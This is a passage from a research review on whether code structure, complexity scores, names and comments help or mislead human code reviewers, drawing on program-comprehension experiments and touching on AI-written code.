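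That experiment measured bug detection, but its conclusion is about a kind of fault, so it doesn't show that reviewers would find the same fault more often in a reorganised program. It does complicate the usual advice to reduce nesting. Programmers often flatten a function by moving its inner parts into new functions elsewhere. Each piece becomes easier to read, but a mistake in how the pieces fit together may become harder to see. A pull request can make this worse if part of the mistake is in code that the change doesn't touch.

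Researchers who study code review count the bugs that people find, but they have tended to vary things other than the structure of the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several such experiments. In one, 183 students reviewed Python code with or without game-like features in the review tool. In another, 85 students and professionals started their review with or without seeing existing comments. A third, with 11 participants, tested a tool that shows which parts of a program a change affects, and people who used it worked faster and found more bugs. In the paper's own experiment, 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, some of them starting from an automatically generated review. None of these experiments compared differently structured versions of the same faulty code.

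### From a wrong prediction to a missed bug

Most of the evidence on structure therefore concerns how people predict a program's output, and its value for code review depends on whether misreading code leads people to approve bugs. This can happen when the misreading hides the bug. Suppose the Java program above is meant to increase both `a` and `b`. It has a bug, because `b` stays at 5, but a reader who mistakenly predicts "3 6" would think it works and approve it.

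But suppose the program is meant to raise `b` only when the first check fails. Then the code is correct, and the same misreading leads the reader to report a bug that doesn't exist. Readers can also misunderstand a faulty program but still reject it because they believe it is wrong in some other way. An error rate on output questions combines all these cases, so a pattern that doubles wrong predictions won't necessarily double the false approval rate.

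A reviewer's misreading is most dangerous when the code's writer shares it. Langhout and Aniche recount a 2019 discussion among developers of GCC, a widely used C compiler. Jonathan Wakely had suggested a warning for people who write `2^16` when they want 2 to the power of 16, which is 65,536. In C, `^` compares the binary digits of the two numbers, so the result is 18. A reviewer who also reads `^` as a power will find nothing wrong. Altered loops may hide bugs in a similar way, since both writer and reviewer expect the standard version.

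Programmers can also answer output questions correctly despite a misunderstanding. One programmer in the think-aloud study believed that C gives "and" and "or" equal priority and works from left to right, when it actually gives "and" higher priority. He still evaluated `0 && 1 || 2` correctly because his rule gives the same answer there, but it would have given the wrong answer for `2 || 1 && 0`. In a review, he could test his understanding on one example, get the right answer, and approve code that goes wrong on another.

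Of the 17 wrong answers in that study, seven had a cause partly or entirely unrelated to the atom being tested. Two students got `0 && 1 || 2` wrong because they didn't know that C treats any nonzero number as true. Such errors are still misreadings, but it is harder to say which structure caused them. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues question whether predicting output is enough to measure comprehension.

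Correctly predicting what code prints is only part of a reviewer's work. An experimenter supplies the input values, but a reviewer has to decide which values to try and what the output should be. Even when convoluted structure doesn't make predictions less accurate, it could make bugs harder to find by slowing the reviewer down, though the experiments on atoms and loops didn't test this. If each trace takes longer, a reviewer with ten minutes will try fewer values and is less likely to reach one that exposes the bug, such as the year 2000 in the leap-year function.

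### Students, snippets and real changes

The think-aloud study suggests that experience helps people read many atoms correctly. Its five students got 14 of their 40 snippets wrong, while its nine professionals got 3 of 72 wrong. The study is small, but the gap is large enough that student error rates are a poor guide to how often experienced reviewers misread atoms. Langhout and Aniche's participants were mostly beginners. Of the 96 who gave their background, 58 were in their first year.

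The professionals in Ajami and colleagues' study still had error rates of 12 to 39 percent in the comparisons of loops and nesting. The countdown clock probably contributed. Another possible reason is that experience helps more with obscure language rules, which a person can learn, than with logic that everyone has to work through step by step.

Researchers have little evidence with which to correct for such differences. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers discussed the weaknesses of their own work in 95 experiments. The researchers mentioned possible weaknesses 409 times, but cited supporting evidence for only 31 of those mentions. Their three most common concerns were the participants' experience, the length of the programs and how comprehension was measured. Of the 18 studies cited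 on these points, 17 did not meet the paper's criteria for evidence. Muñoz Barón and colleagues conclude that the influence of many such factors may depend on the design of each experiment, so it would be wrong to dismiss all results from students or to apply them unchanged to professionals.

Results from short snippets may also not carry over to full systems. Feitelson argues that understanding a full system differs from understanding a small amount of code, because people build up their knowledge over time. A short experiment can at best isolate one step of that process. In a real change, a reviewer who misreads a line might be able to correct the mistake with help from a description, a test or a colleague. But the reviewer also has more lines to misread and less attention for each.

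Code that researchers write for an experiment can also make bugs unusually easy to find. Feitelson describes a program for converting names in which the planted error was a call to a function that makes a letter lowercase instead of the one that capitalises it. The program had no legitimate use for the lowercase function and never called the capitalising one, so participants could have spotted the error from those clues. For more realistic experiments, Feitelson cites proposals to hire professionals for days or months and give them access to an entire system, as they would have at work. This costs far more than sending out a link to an online game.

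## Do complexity and readability scores measure how hard code is to check?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers who compare AI-written code with human-written code usually run a tool that computes a score from the text. Wen and colleagues measured the cyclomatic complexity of programs from their RLHF-trained model, and some studies of coding agents score verbosity or structural erosion. Claims that AI code is "less readable" are often based on a change in such a score, but they also need evidence that code with a worse score is harder for people to check.

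### A score learned from people's ratings

Buse and Weimer had 120 people rate 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 (least readable) to 5 (most readable). Holst and Dobslaw (2021), in *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics*, describe how the ratings became a score. A snippet counted as readable if its average rating was at least 3.14. Buse and Weimer measured 25 features of each snippet, such as the length of its lines and the number of names in it, and fitted a logistic regression:

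p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₅x₂₅))

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Fitting chooses weights that make p close to 1 for snippets in the readable group and close to 0 for the others. For new code, p estimates the probability that the raters would have put it in the readable group. Long lines, many names and heavy use of brackets and punctuation lowered the score most.

The raters gave an opinion and didn't have to show that they understood the code. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between readable and understandable code with four tidy lines that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a request. The names are clear, but a programmer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the function that fetches the cookie might return nothing or stop with an error.

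The snippets were also very short. Holst and Dobslaw report that Buse and Weimer's tool tends to score code much longer than seven lines at 0.0. Later models included features such as visual alignment and the consistency of comments with the code, and matched people's ratings better.

These models have done poorly at detecting improvements. Holst and Dobslaw cite two studies of changes that programmers had made specifically to improve their code. In one, neither cyclomatic complexity nor the readability models adequately detected the improvements. In the other, the readability score sometimes fell after a change meant to make code more readable. When Holst and Dobslaw rewrote parts of an open-source Java project in a different programming style, cyclomatic complexity fell, which indicates an improvement, but the readability scores also fell, which indicates the opposite.

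### Cognitive Complexity

In 2017, SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity, a score meant to reflect how hard code is to understand. In the white paper *Cognitive Complexity*, Campbell (2021) argues that cyclomatic complexity is good at measuring how hard code is to test but bad at measuring how hard it is to maintain.

Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) summarise the main rules of Cognitive Complexity in *An Empirical Evaluation of the "Cognitive Complexity" Measure as a Predictor*. Each `if` or loop adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. Each unbroken run of the same logical operator, such as "a and b and c", adds 1. Three nested `if` statements or loops therefore score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while three in a row score 3. Both arrangements have a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

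Here is the count for the nested leap-year function.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    result = False
    skip = False
    if year % 4 == 0:          # adds 1
        if year % 100 == 0:    # adds 2 (one level deep)
            skip = True
        if not skip:           # adds 2 (one level deep)
            result = True
    return result
```

The total is 5. The one-line version scores 1, for its single "and". A correct function needs the rule about 400 as well:

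```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

| Version | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One line, missing the rule about 400 | 2 | 1 |
| Nested, missing the rule about 400 | 4 | 5 |
| One line, correct | 3 | 2 |

Cognitive Complexity separates the two faulty versions more sharply than cyclomatic complexity, which fits the intuition that the nested one is harder to follow. But the faulty one-line version has the best score in both columns. It is simpler than the correct function because it leaves out a required rule. Neither score accounts for names or for the effort of remembering what the flags hold.

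SonarSource's early evidence came from 22 open-source projects, where developers mostly fixed the code the tool flagged. The company reported a 77 percent acceptance rate. This shows that developers were willing to act on the score, but not that the flagged code was hard to understand.

### Validation against people's performance

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, tested Cognitive Complexity on data from ten earlier experiments. The data contained about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets, and roughly half of the evaluations were ratings collected by Buse and Weimer. They calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between Cognitive Complexity and each measure of understanding, then averaged the results across experiments.

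| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer over code with higher scores and rated it as harder. The scores correlated only weakly with correctness, and in at least one experiment people did better on the code with higher scores. Muñoz Barón and colleagues call Cognitive Complexity the first validated measure based on code alone that reflects at least some aspects of understandability. They also warn that nearly all the snippets were simple. Only two of the ten experiments included any code with a score above 15, SonarSource's default threshold for reporting a function as too complex.

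Lavazza and colleagues re-analysed the same ten data sets to test whether Cognitive Complexity is better than older scores, which a correlation with time doesn't show. They tried to predict people's times, answers, ratings and brain activity from each score separately. Cognitive Complexity and cyclomatic complexity did about equally well in 23 of 29 comparisons. Cognitive Complexity was slightly better in four and slightly worse in two. Against a plain count of lines, it was better in four comparisons, worse in five and about the same in 20. None of the scores predicted well. Reading times predicted from Cognitive Complexity were off by an average of 13 to 50 percent of the mean time, depending on the experiment.

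In a broader earlier study, Scalabrino and colleagues found that none of 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the developer's experience correlated more than weakly with any measure of understanding. They asked 63 students and professional developers to read Java methods, mostly 30 to 70 lines long, from ten real systems. Participants could look at related code and search the web. They then said whether they understood the method, and those who said yes answered three questions about it. The study produced 444 evaluations. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity and several readability scores, but not Cognitive Complexity.

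Their measure of deception comes closer to capturing a false approval than anything else in this research. They counted a method as deceptive for a participant who claimed to understand it but got fewer than two of the three questions right. This happened in about 20 percent of the evaluations. Participants claimed to understand the method in about 69 percent of evaluations, so roughly three in ten of those claims were wrong. Only two of the metrics correlated with deception even weakly, and cyclomatic complexity was not one of them. When the researchers combined metrics into models to predict deception, the models' predictions that a method would deceive a participant were right only about 31 percent of the time on average, not much better than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

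Scalabrino and colleagues later showed the most deceptive method to five experienced developers, and three said they understood it. When the interviewers asked for a precise description, one of the three realised he didn't know why the method contained a loop. A reviewer who isn't asked to describe the code might approve it.

How well someone understood a method depended slightly more on the person than on the method. More recent studies also suggest that the reader matters. Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023), in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, used code measures to build models of understandability with an average error of around 30 percent, but their data came from only three master's students. Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2025), in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, repeated the study on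 the same code with bachelor's students and found no correlation between the code measures and understanding. They think the second group's much wider range of skill hid any effect of the code. *GazePrinter* (2026) adds that these complexity scores stay the same as a programmer becomes familiar with a piece of code, even though someone who has worked on it for a month reads it differently from a newcomer.

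### Brain imaging

Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, looked for signs of mental effort that response times and answers might not show. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. Nineteen students lay in a scanner and worked out what 16 short Java programs would print, with up to 60 seconds for each. The researchers had removed helpful context from the programs so that participants had to read them line by line. A network of brain areas that is active when the mind wanders becomes less active during demanding tasks, and the researchers used the size of this drop to measure mental effort.

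*A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (Peitek, 2022) reports the full results. The table gives rank correlations for four of the 41 metrics. Halstead's measure is based on the symbols in a program, and DepDegree counts how often one step depends on a value set in another.

| Metric | Correct answers | Time taken | Difficulty as rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.46 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
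| Halstead | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| DepDegree | −0.41 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

Cyclomatic complexity was also unrelated to mental effort, while lines of code and Halstead's measure correlated moderately with it. Cognitive Complexity predicted activity in the brain areas used for comprehension somewhat better than cyclomatic complexity did, but its correlations were small at best.

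Two of the programs, both 17 lines long, show how cyclomatic complexity can mislead. One calculated the average of a list and had a cyclomatic complexity of 3, but only 47 percent of participants got it right, in an average of 49 seconds. The other, a "hurricane check" made of `if` and `else` branches, had a cyclomatic complexity of 7, and everyone got it right in about 22 seconds. So a program with more than twice the score can be much easier to read. But with only 16 programs, a few cases like these can strongly affect a correlation, so the study can't show that cyclomatic complexity never matters.

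### Longer code tends to score higher

Complexity scores tend to rise with length because a longer function usually has room for more decisions. In the imaging study, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code correlated at 0.57. People also need more time to read 40 lines than 10, even if the lines are simple. A complexity score can therefore correlate with reading time even if the decisions themselves don't slow anyone down. Muñoz Barón and colleagues' averages don't separate the effect of length from the effect of decisions. Lavazza and colleagues found that a line count predicts about as well, which is a reason to suspect that length explains much of the correlation.

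Dividing the complexity score by the number of lines to correct for length can reverse a sensible ranking. The nested leap-year function has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 over nine lines, or 0.44 per line. The one-line version has a complexity of 2 over two lines, counting the line that names the function, or 1 per line. The nested version, with its two flags, is then rated less than half as complex as the one-line version. Comparing programs of similar length that solve the same problem avoids this, but it leaves out cases in which the extra length itself makes the code harder to check.

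Cyclomatic complexity also depends on how a programmer divides the code into functions. A function with nine decision points has a cyclomatic complexity of 10. If it is split into three functions with three decision points each, each scores 4. The average per function falls from 10 to 4 and the total rises from 10 to 12, although the program still makes the same nine decisions. Studies that report averages and studies that report totals could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same code.

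### Slow reading and missed bugs

Only one of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues used asked people to find bugs. In it, 72 professional programmers looked at six snippets with Cognitive Complexity scores between 1 and 4. The data set recorded how long they took but not how many bugs they missed, so the average correlation of 0.54 between Cognitive Complexity and time doesn't show whether people miss more bugs in more complex code.

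Slower reading could even prevent mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code to make sure they get it right, which would explain why the score correlated much more strongly with time than with correctness. A reviewer with no deadline might then take longer over complex code but catch just as many bugs, while one who runs out of time might miss some.

People can also make mistakes without slowing down, as participants in Ajami and colleagues' study did with loops that skipped an item. Starting a loop at 1 instead of 0 doesn't change either complexity score.

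SonarSource describes high Cognitive Complexity as a strong predictor of future defects. Buse and Weimer found that an automatic bug-finding tool reported more defects in code with lower readability scores. Both claims are about where bugs occur, not how many of them reviewers miss.

### What a rise in cyclomatic complexity means

Suppose the average cyclomatic complexity of a model's programs rises from 4 to 6 after a change in training. If researchers used the same tool on the same problems, and the model still divides its code into functions in the same way, then by definition the average function has two more decision points and two more independent paths to test. Readers may also need somewhat more time, but the validation studies support this prediction only weakly, especially if the programs have also become longer.

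The rise may have come from the model handling cases it used to ignore. It doesn't establish that the programs are less readable, that reviewers will approve more wrong ones, or that the added complexity is accidental. The correct leap-year function scores 3, while the faulty one-line version scores 2 and the faulty nested version scores 4, so fixing a bug can raise or lower the score. Researchers who want to know whether a model has begun to write needlessly complicated code should therefore compare correct programs with correct ones and wrong programs with wrong ones, on the same problems, and then have people read them.

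A steady score isn't proof of readable code either, since cyclomatic complexity ignores names and comments.

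## Do names, comments and familiar patterns help reviewers or mislead them?

Programmers rely on names and comments to work out what code does. Accurate names help people find bugs somewhat faster, but experiments haven't shown that they help people find more bugs. Wrong names and comments can give readers a false idea of what the code does, and readers may then check only whether the code seems to fit that idea.

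### How readers guess what a program does

In 1978 Ruven Brooks, who studied how programmers think, proposed that people understand a program by guessing what it does and then refining the guess. According to Wyrich, Brooks first used the word "beacon" in a fuller version of the theory in 1983. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes the process in detail. Suppose someone opens a program called `print_ranking`.

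1. The name alone is enough for a first guess, for example that the program prints players in order of their scores.
2. The reader breaks this guess down into more specific ones. The program must read the scores, sort them and print them.
3. Once a guess is specific enough to check, the reader scans the code for a beacon, a visible detail that usually goes with the operation. For sorting, this could be a pair of loops around some lines that compare two values and swap them.
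4. When satisfied, the reader links those lines to the guess, counts them as explained and goes on to the next guess.

A beacon makes a guess about the code more likely to be right but doesn't prove it. Tiemens notes that a swap could be part of a sort or of something else, such as an undo operation. Even if the code does sort, a reader who stops at the swap may not notice that the comparison is reversed and puts the lowest score first.

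People are also slow to give up a guess about what code does. According to Tiemens, they rarely think of many alternatives and usually try again to fit the code to their existing guess. For example, someone who knows that a program prints numbers in ascending order will keep believing that it sorts them, even after failing to find any sorting code.

Other researchers thought that people work in the opposite direction, grouping lines into small chunks and combining these until they understand the whole program. According to Wyrich, Koenemann and Robertson later concluded that programmers mostly start from guesses and read line by line when they have no guess or their guesses fail. If so, removing helpful names should make people read more slowly but perhaps more carefully.

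### Early tests of beacons

Susan Wiedenbeck tested the theory by having experts and novices briefly study a sorting program and then recall as much of it as they could. Tiemens reports that the experts recalled 77 percent of the beacon lines and 47 percent of the other lines. The novices recalled 13 percent of the beacon lines and 30 percent of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. It may also have had little to do with beacons, since the novices tended to recall the program from the top and many of the beacon lines were deep inside it.

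In Wiedenbeck's study, experts sometimes remembered seeing a sort but not which sorting method it was. A reviewer who recognizes code this way could miss a bug, because bugs are usually in the details. Wiedenbeck measured memory, though, and didn't ask anyone to find a bug.

Names can serve as beacons too. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, credit Gellenbeck and Cook with showing in 1991 that meaningful procedure and variable names help people understand programs. In the first of their own experiments, 45 programmers rated how likely single lines of code were to come from a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. They rated the line containing the name `binarysearch` highest. They also rated the midpoint calculation as more typical when it used the names `mid`,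 `high` and `low` than when the same calculation used `m`, `x` and `y`.

Crosby and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 19 programmers as they read a whole binary search program. The experienced programmers concentrated on the most informative parts, while the novices paid about equal attention to everything. Experienced reviewers are therefore probably more likely both to benefit from a good beacon and to skip lines that look routine.

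Familiar patterns also create expectations. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich argued that experts know standard program fragments, called plans, and conventions, called rules of discourse. One such rule is that a word used as a variable name should relate to the variable's purpose. A program that keeps the smallest number it has seen in a variable called `max` breaks this rule, even if it runs correctly.

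Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold tested such ideas in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* with pairs of programs that did the same job, one following the usual plans and one departing from them. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) report that the unconventional programs disrupted experienced programmers' understanding. The professionals in Ajami and colleagues' experiment who misread loops that skipped an item probably made a similar mistake by expecting the standard loop.

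### Faster searches with descriptive names

More recent experiments have asked people to find bugs. In one by Hofmeister and colleagues, professional developers looked for defects in code whose names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words. They were about 19 percent faster when the names were whole words. The advantage appeared only when they had to understand the code, not when they were looking for errors such as a missing bracket.

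*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether longer names are better still. It compared short names, mostly single words such as `input` and `result`, with descriptive ones such as `underScore` and `convertedInput`. The results cover 88 Java developers, mainly students, who each searched two 27-line programs for a semantic error and two more for a syntax error. Participants could see only seven lines at a time, so the researchers could record which part they were reading.

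With descriptive names, participants found semantic errors about 14 percent faster, or roughly 30 seconds sooner. They also changed reading direction 24 percent less often, perhaps because they needed to go back and check what a name referred to less often. The names made no difference to how quickly they found syntax errors.

| Programming experience | Average time with short names | Average time with descriptive names |
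|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years | 238 s | 226 s |
| 7 years or more | 208 s | 160 s |

Only the more experienced group was significantly faster. This fits Brooks's theory, because a descriptive name can only remind readers of what they already know.

The number of failed attempts was about the same with both kinds of names. This is weak evidence about missed bugs, because Schankin and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or more than ten minutes to find a defect, and those people are the most like a reviewer who misses a bug. The participants also knew that every program contained an error, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether there is one.

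Good names can also expose a mistake. One of the programs contained an error like the one Feitelson described, where the code makes a letter lowercase instead of capitalising it. In the version with descriptive names, the program calls a function named `lowercaseFirstLetter`, so a reader who knows the goal can see from the name alone that the operation is wrong. But if the program called `capitalizeFirstLetter` and the mistake were inside that function, the call would look right, and the name would give the reader a reason not to look inside it.

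### Experiments that found no difference

Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, in *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, found that whether names were full words or abbreviations made no difference to how quickly or how well people fixed faults. They ran four experiments with a total of 100 participants, 84 of them students and 16 new employees of software companies. The programs were between about 200 and 1,400 lines long, much longer than in most of this research. The researchers made two versions of each program, one with only abbreviated names and one with only full words. They removed all the comments from both versions and planted the same two to six faults in each, such as a wrong operator, a missing `return` or one variable used in place of another.

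In another experiment, 43 people debugged three programs. Each program had two versions that differed only in one pair of names, which were either similar, like `i` and `j`, or easy to tell apart, like `row` and `column`. Advanced programmers' success and speed differed somewhat between the versions, but chance could explain the differences.

These results may conflict less than they seem. Most programmers learn as much from an abbreviation such as `len` or `cnt` as from `length` or `count`. Lawrie and colleagues found that 100 programmers understood code better with full words or abbreviations than with single letters, but found no significant difference between words and abbreviations. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Hofmeister's participants were faster with words than with abbreviations.

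The benefit may also be too small for most experiments to detect. In Schankin and colleagues' experiment, the style of names explained about 2 percent of the variation in people's times, and the effect barely reached statistical significance. A comparison of that kind needs about 110 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect. The experiment with 43 people would probably miss it, and so might each of Scanniello and colleagues' experiments, the largest of which had 49. Their participants also had relatively little experience, and Schankin and colleagues found no significant benefit among less experienced participants.

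One explanation comes from a follow-up in which Scanniello and colleagues studied six professional developers doing the same kind of task. When the names were abbreviated, the developers worked more methodically and looked at more of the surrounding code, but they seldom expanded the abbreviations. If people make up for poor names by reading more carefully, an experiment can find no difference in results even though the names changed how people read. A hurried reviewer might not be able to compensate this way.

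Bug counts from real projects are also inconclusive. Schankin and colleagues cite one study in which code quality was best with names of two to four words, and another in which methods with compound names for local variables needed more bug fixes. They point out that programmers in the second study may not have found the bugs in the methods with short names.

### Names that mislead

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson wanted to measure how much good names help, but found that some of the names they had picked did harm. They asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods (functions) from widely used code libraries, with the method names hidden. Each developer saw some methods with the original variable names from the start. In the others, the variables were first labelled `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and the researchers revealed the real names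 in two stages.

| Method | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 min, two of four wrong | 8–12 min, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong, one gave up | all correct |

For the first three methods, developers who had the names from the start were significantly faster. The `reverse` method reverses part of a list, and its code subtracts 1 to leave out the item at the end position. Everyone who started with letters instead of names missed this until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. One said, "from the start I saw the -1 but did not treat it right". Mistakes about whether to include the last item are common bugs, so a precise name could help a reviewer catch one.

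By contrast, the names in the `replaceChars` method misled developers. The method replaces individual characters, using two parameters called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. If the first is "hl" and the second is "jp", it changes every h to j and every l to p, so "hello" becomes "jeppo". Three of the four developers who saw these names at the start said the purpose was clear from the parameters and they only needed to confirm it. But they thought the method replaced the whole string "hl" with "jp", which would leave "hello" unchanged. Only one of the three corrected the mistake, after looking at the code more closely.

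Brooks's theory predicts this when a beacon is wrong or ambiguous. The developers formed a guess from the names, read the code to confirm it and kept it even though the code did something else. A reviewer with the same misconception would approve a call to `replaceChars` in a program that needed to replace whole words.

In `abbreviateMiddle`, a numeric variable had a name that looked like a misspelling of "target string". Developers were also unsure what the parameter `length` was the length of.

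Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The evidence is suggestive but slight, since it comes from a handful of people and two methods. The developers who started with letters in place of names did better, but they also saw the real names later, so their results don't show that code should have no meaningful names. Tracing the code before seeing the names may have protected them from being misled.

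Three of the six methods Avidan and Feitelson selected turned out to have confusing names. Nobody had chosen the names to mislead, and the two researchers hadn't noticed the problems when they selected the methods. They cite research by Furnas and colleagues in which two people had a less than 20 percent chance of choosing the same word for something. A name can therefore seem accurate to the person who wrote it and suggest something else to the reviewer.

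### Names and comments that contradict the code

Researchers call such recurring mismatches linguistic antipatterns, in which a name or comment conflicts with what the code does or with another part of its description. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues used examples from a catalogue of 17 antipatterns, including these four.

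| Antipattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition missing from the code | A comment describes a special case that the code doesn't handle |
| Comment contradicts the method | The comment says "last index", but the method finds the first |
| Name suggests many values | `currentValues` holds a single number |
| Name suggests one value | `potentialString` holds a list of strings |

Fakhoury and colleagues took three Java methods of 30 to 40 lines from open-source projects and put a one-line bug in each. They made four versions of each faulty method: one otherwise clean, one with linguistic antipatterns, one with poor structure and formatting, and one with both. Each of 25 students searched for the bug in three of the methods and could give up.

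| Version | Bugs found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 (76%) | 3 min 21 s |
| Linguistic antipatterns | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5 min 13 s |
| Poor structure | 11 of 20 (55%) | 4 min 3 s |
| Both | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 min 57 s |

This experiment is unusually relevant to code review because it measured how often people found the same bug in clearer and less clear versions of a method. The results point in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. People found 13 bugs in the version with antipatterns, and would have found 15 at the clean version's success rate. Fakhoury and colleagues don't report a significance test for these success rates. The version with poor structure also had fewer comments and less readable names, so its result can't be attributed to structure alone.

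The students wore a headband that measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which rises and falls with mental effort. Antipatterns significantly increased mental effort, and not just while people were looking at the misleading words. In one of the three methods, readers of the clean version worked hardest mostly on conditions and function calls, while readers of the version with antipatterns worked hardest mostly on comments.

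The students who found the bug in the version with both problems worked harder on it than on clean code. Four students showed less effort on that version than on a clean one, and all four missed the bug. Students who thought they had found the bug tended to rate the task as easier, even when they were wrong, so a reviewer's feeling that code was easy to check is not much evidence that they checked it correctly.

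Researchers know less about accurate comments, partly because they often remove comments to study names. Avidan and Feitelson removed them, as did Scanniello and colleagues, who did so in case the comments affected the results. When some of Fakhoury's participants came to a call to an unfamiliar function, they either read its documentation or worked out its purpose from an accurate comment above it. Relying on the comment saves time, but it gives the right answer only if the comment is true.

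Clear names can have the same effect. In Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, everyone who saw the method `repeat` with its names replaced by letters looked up a system function that it used, but nobody who had the names from the start did. Those who had the names weren't wrong about the method, but they left part of it unchecked.

### A comment that states the missing rule

The leap-year function can show how a wrong cue might affect a reviewer. In an earlier version, both the comment and the code left out the rule about years divisible by 400. In this version, the comment states the rule, but the code still doesn't follow it.

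```python
def is_leap(year):
    # Century years skip the leap day unless they divide by 400.
    skips_leap_day = year % 100 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and not skips_leap_day
```

For the year 2000, `skips_leap_day` is True because 2000 is divisible by 100, so the function wrongly returns False. The variable's name is inaccurate, since it should be True only for centuries that really do skip the leap day. A correct version of that line would be:

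```python
    skips_leap_day = year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0
```

A reviewer who knows the calendar might check whether the programmer remembered all three leap-year rules. The comment mentions 400, which looks like the beacon the reviewer needs. The next line deals with centuries and uses a name that fits the comment. The last line reads almost like English: the year is divisible by 4 and doesn't skip the leap day. All three rules now seem to be covered, and a reviewer who works as Brooks described could count these lines as explained without noticing that 400 never appears in the code itself.

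The same comment could also help a reviewer find the bug. Someone who had forgotten the 400-year rule would learn it from the comment, and could then look for it in the code or test the code with the year 2000. The earlier version gave them no clue.

One of the antipatterns that Fakhoury and colleagues used was a comment describing a condition the code lacks. Six participants pointed out the mismatch, and all six said they had spent time searching the code for the condition without finding it. So people sometimes check comments against code. But these students knew that the method contained a bug and were looking for anything suspicious, so they had more reason to search than a reviewer who expects the code to be correct.

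### Names and comments in AI-written code

AI-written code usually has descriptive names and plenty of comments. The experiments suggest that experienced reviewers will read the code somewhat faster if these are accurate. Inaccurate ones could mislead reviewers more than the vague names people often choose, because a detailed name leads the reader to a more definite guess about what the code does.

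The request given to a language model often states what the program should do, and the model may be prone to repeating this in a name or comment even when its code does something else. The comment in the leap-year example could have arisen this way if the request mentioned the rule about 400. A human programmer can make the same mistake, for instance by writing the comment first and then forgetting to code the special case.

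There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work by Fan and colleagues on bugs in code from Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model. One problem they found was names that indicated the wrong algorithm. Current models are far more capable, so this finding doesn't show that the problem is still common.

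Ji and colleagues examined eight open-source projects from October 2021 to October 2025, using software that estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. The comments it flagged were mostly explanations or notes about the code. The researchers studied how common these comments were and how they were written, including their grammar and punctuation, but didn't check whether they were true. They had no record of who wrote each comment, so people may have written some of the flagged ones.

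To find out how often AI-written comments are wrong, researchers would have to compare each one with what the code does, which takes much more work than running a detector. They would also need to examine comments on faulty code separately, because a model could write accurate comments in nearly all its programs and still mislead reviewers if the inaccurate ones were concentrated in the programs with bugs.

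Reviewers should also be careful about assuming that code is correct because its comments match it. When one model writes both, both can reflect the same misunderstanding. It is better to check the code against a requirement that someone wrote separately. The same cues can also sway AI models that judge code, so asking one for a second opinion may not help.

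## Do reviewers miss bugs for reasons other than readability?

People can miss bugs even in clear code. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, students missed the bug in 4 of 17 searches of the clean versions. Reviewers may be looking for a different kind of problem, losing concentration or trying to read too much.

Researchers have tested some of these explanations by keeping the code the same and changing the instructions, the order of the files, or the label naming the author. Instructions and file order can greatly change how many bugs reviewers find. It is harder to tell whether they matter more than the form of the code, because few experiments on form have measured how many bugs reviewers find.

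### Telling reviewers what to look for

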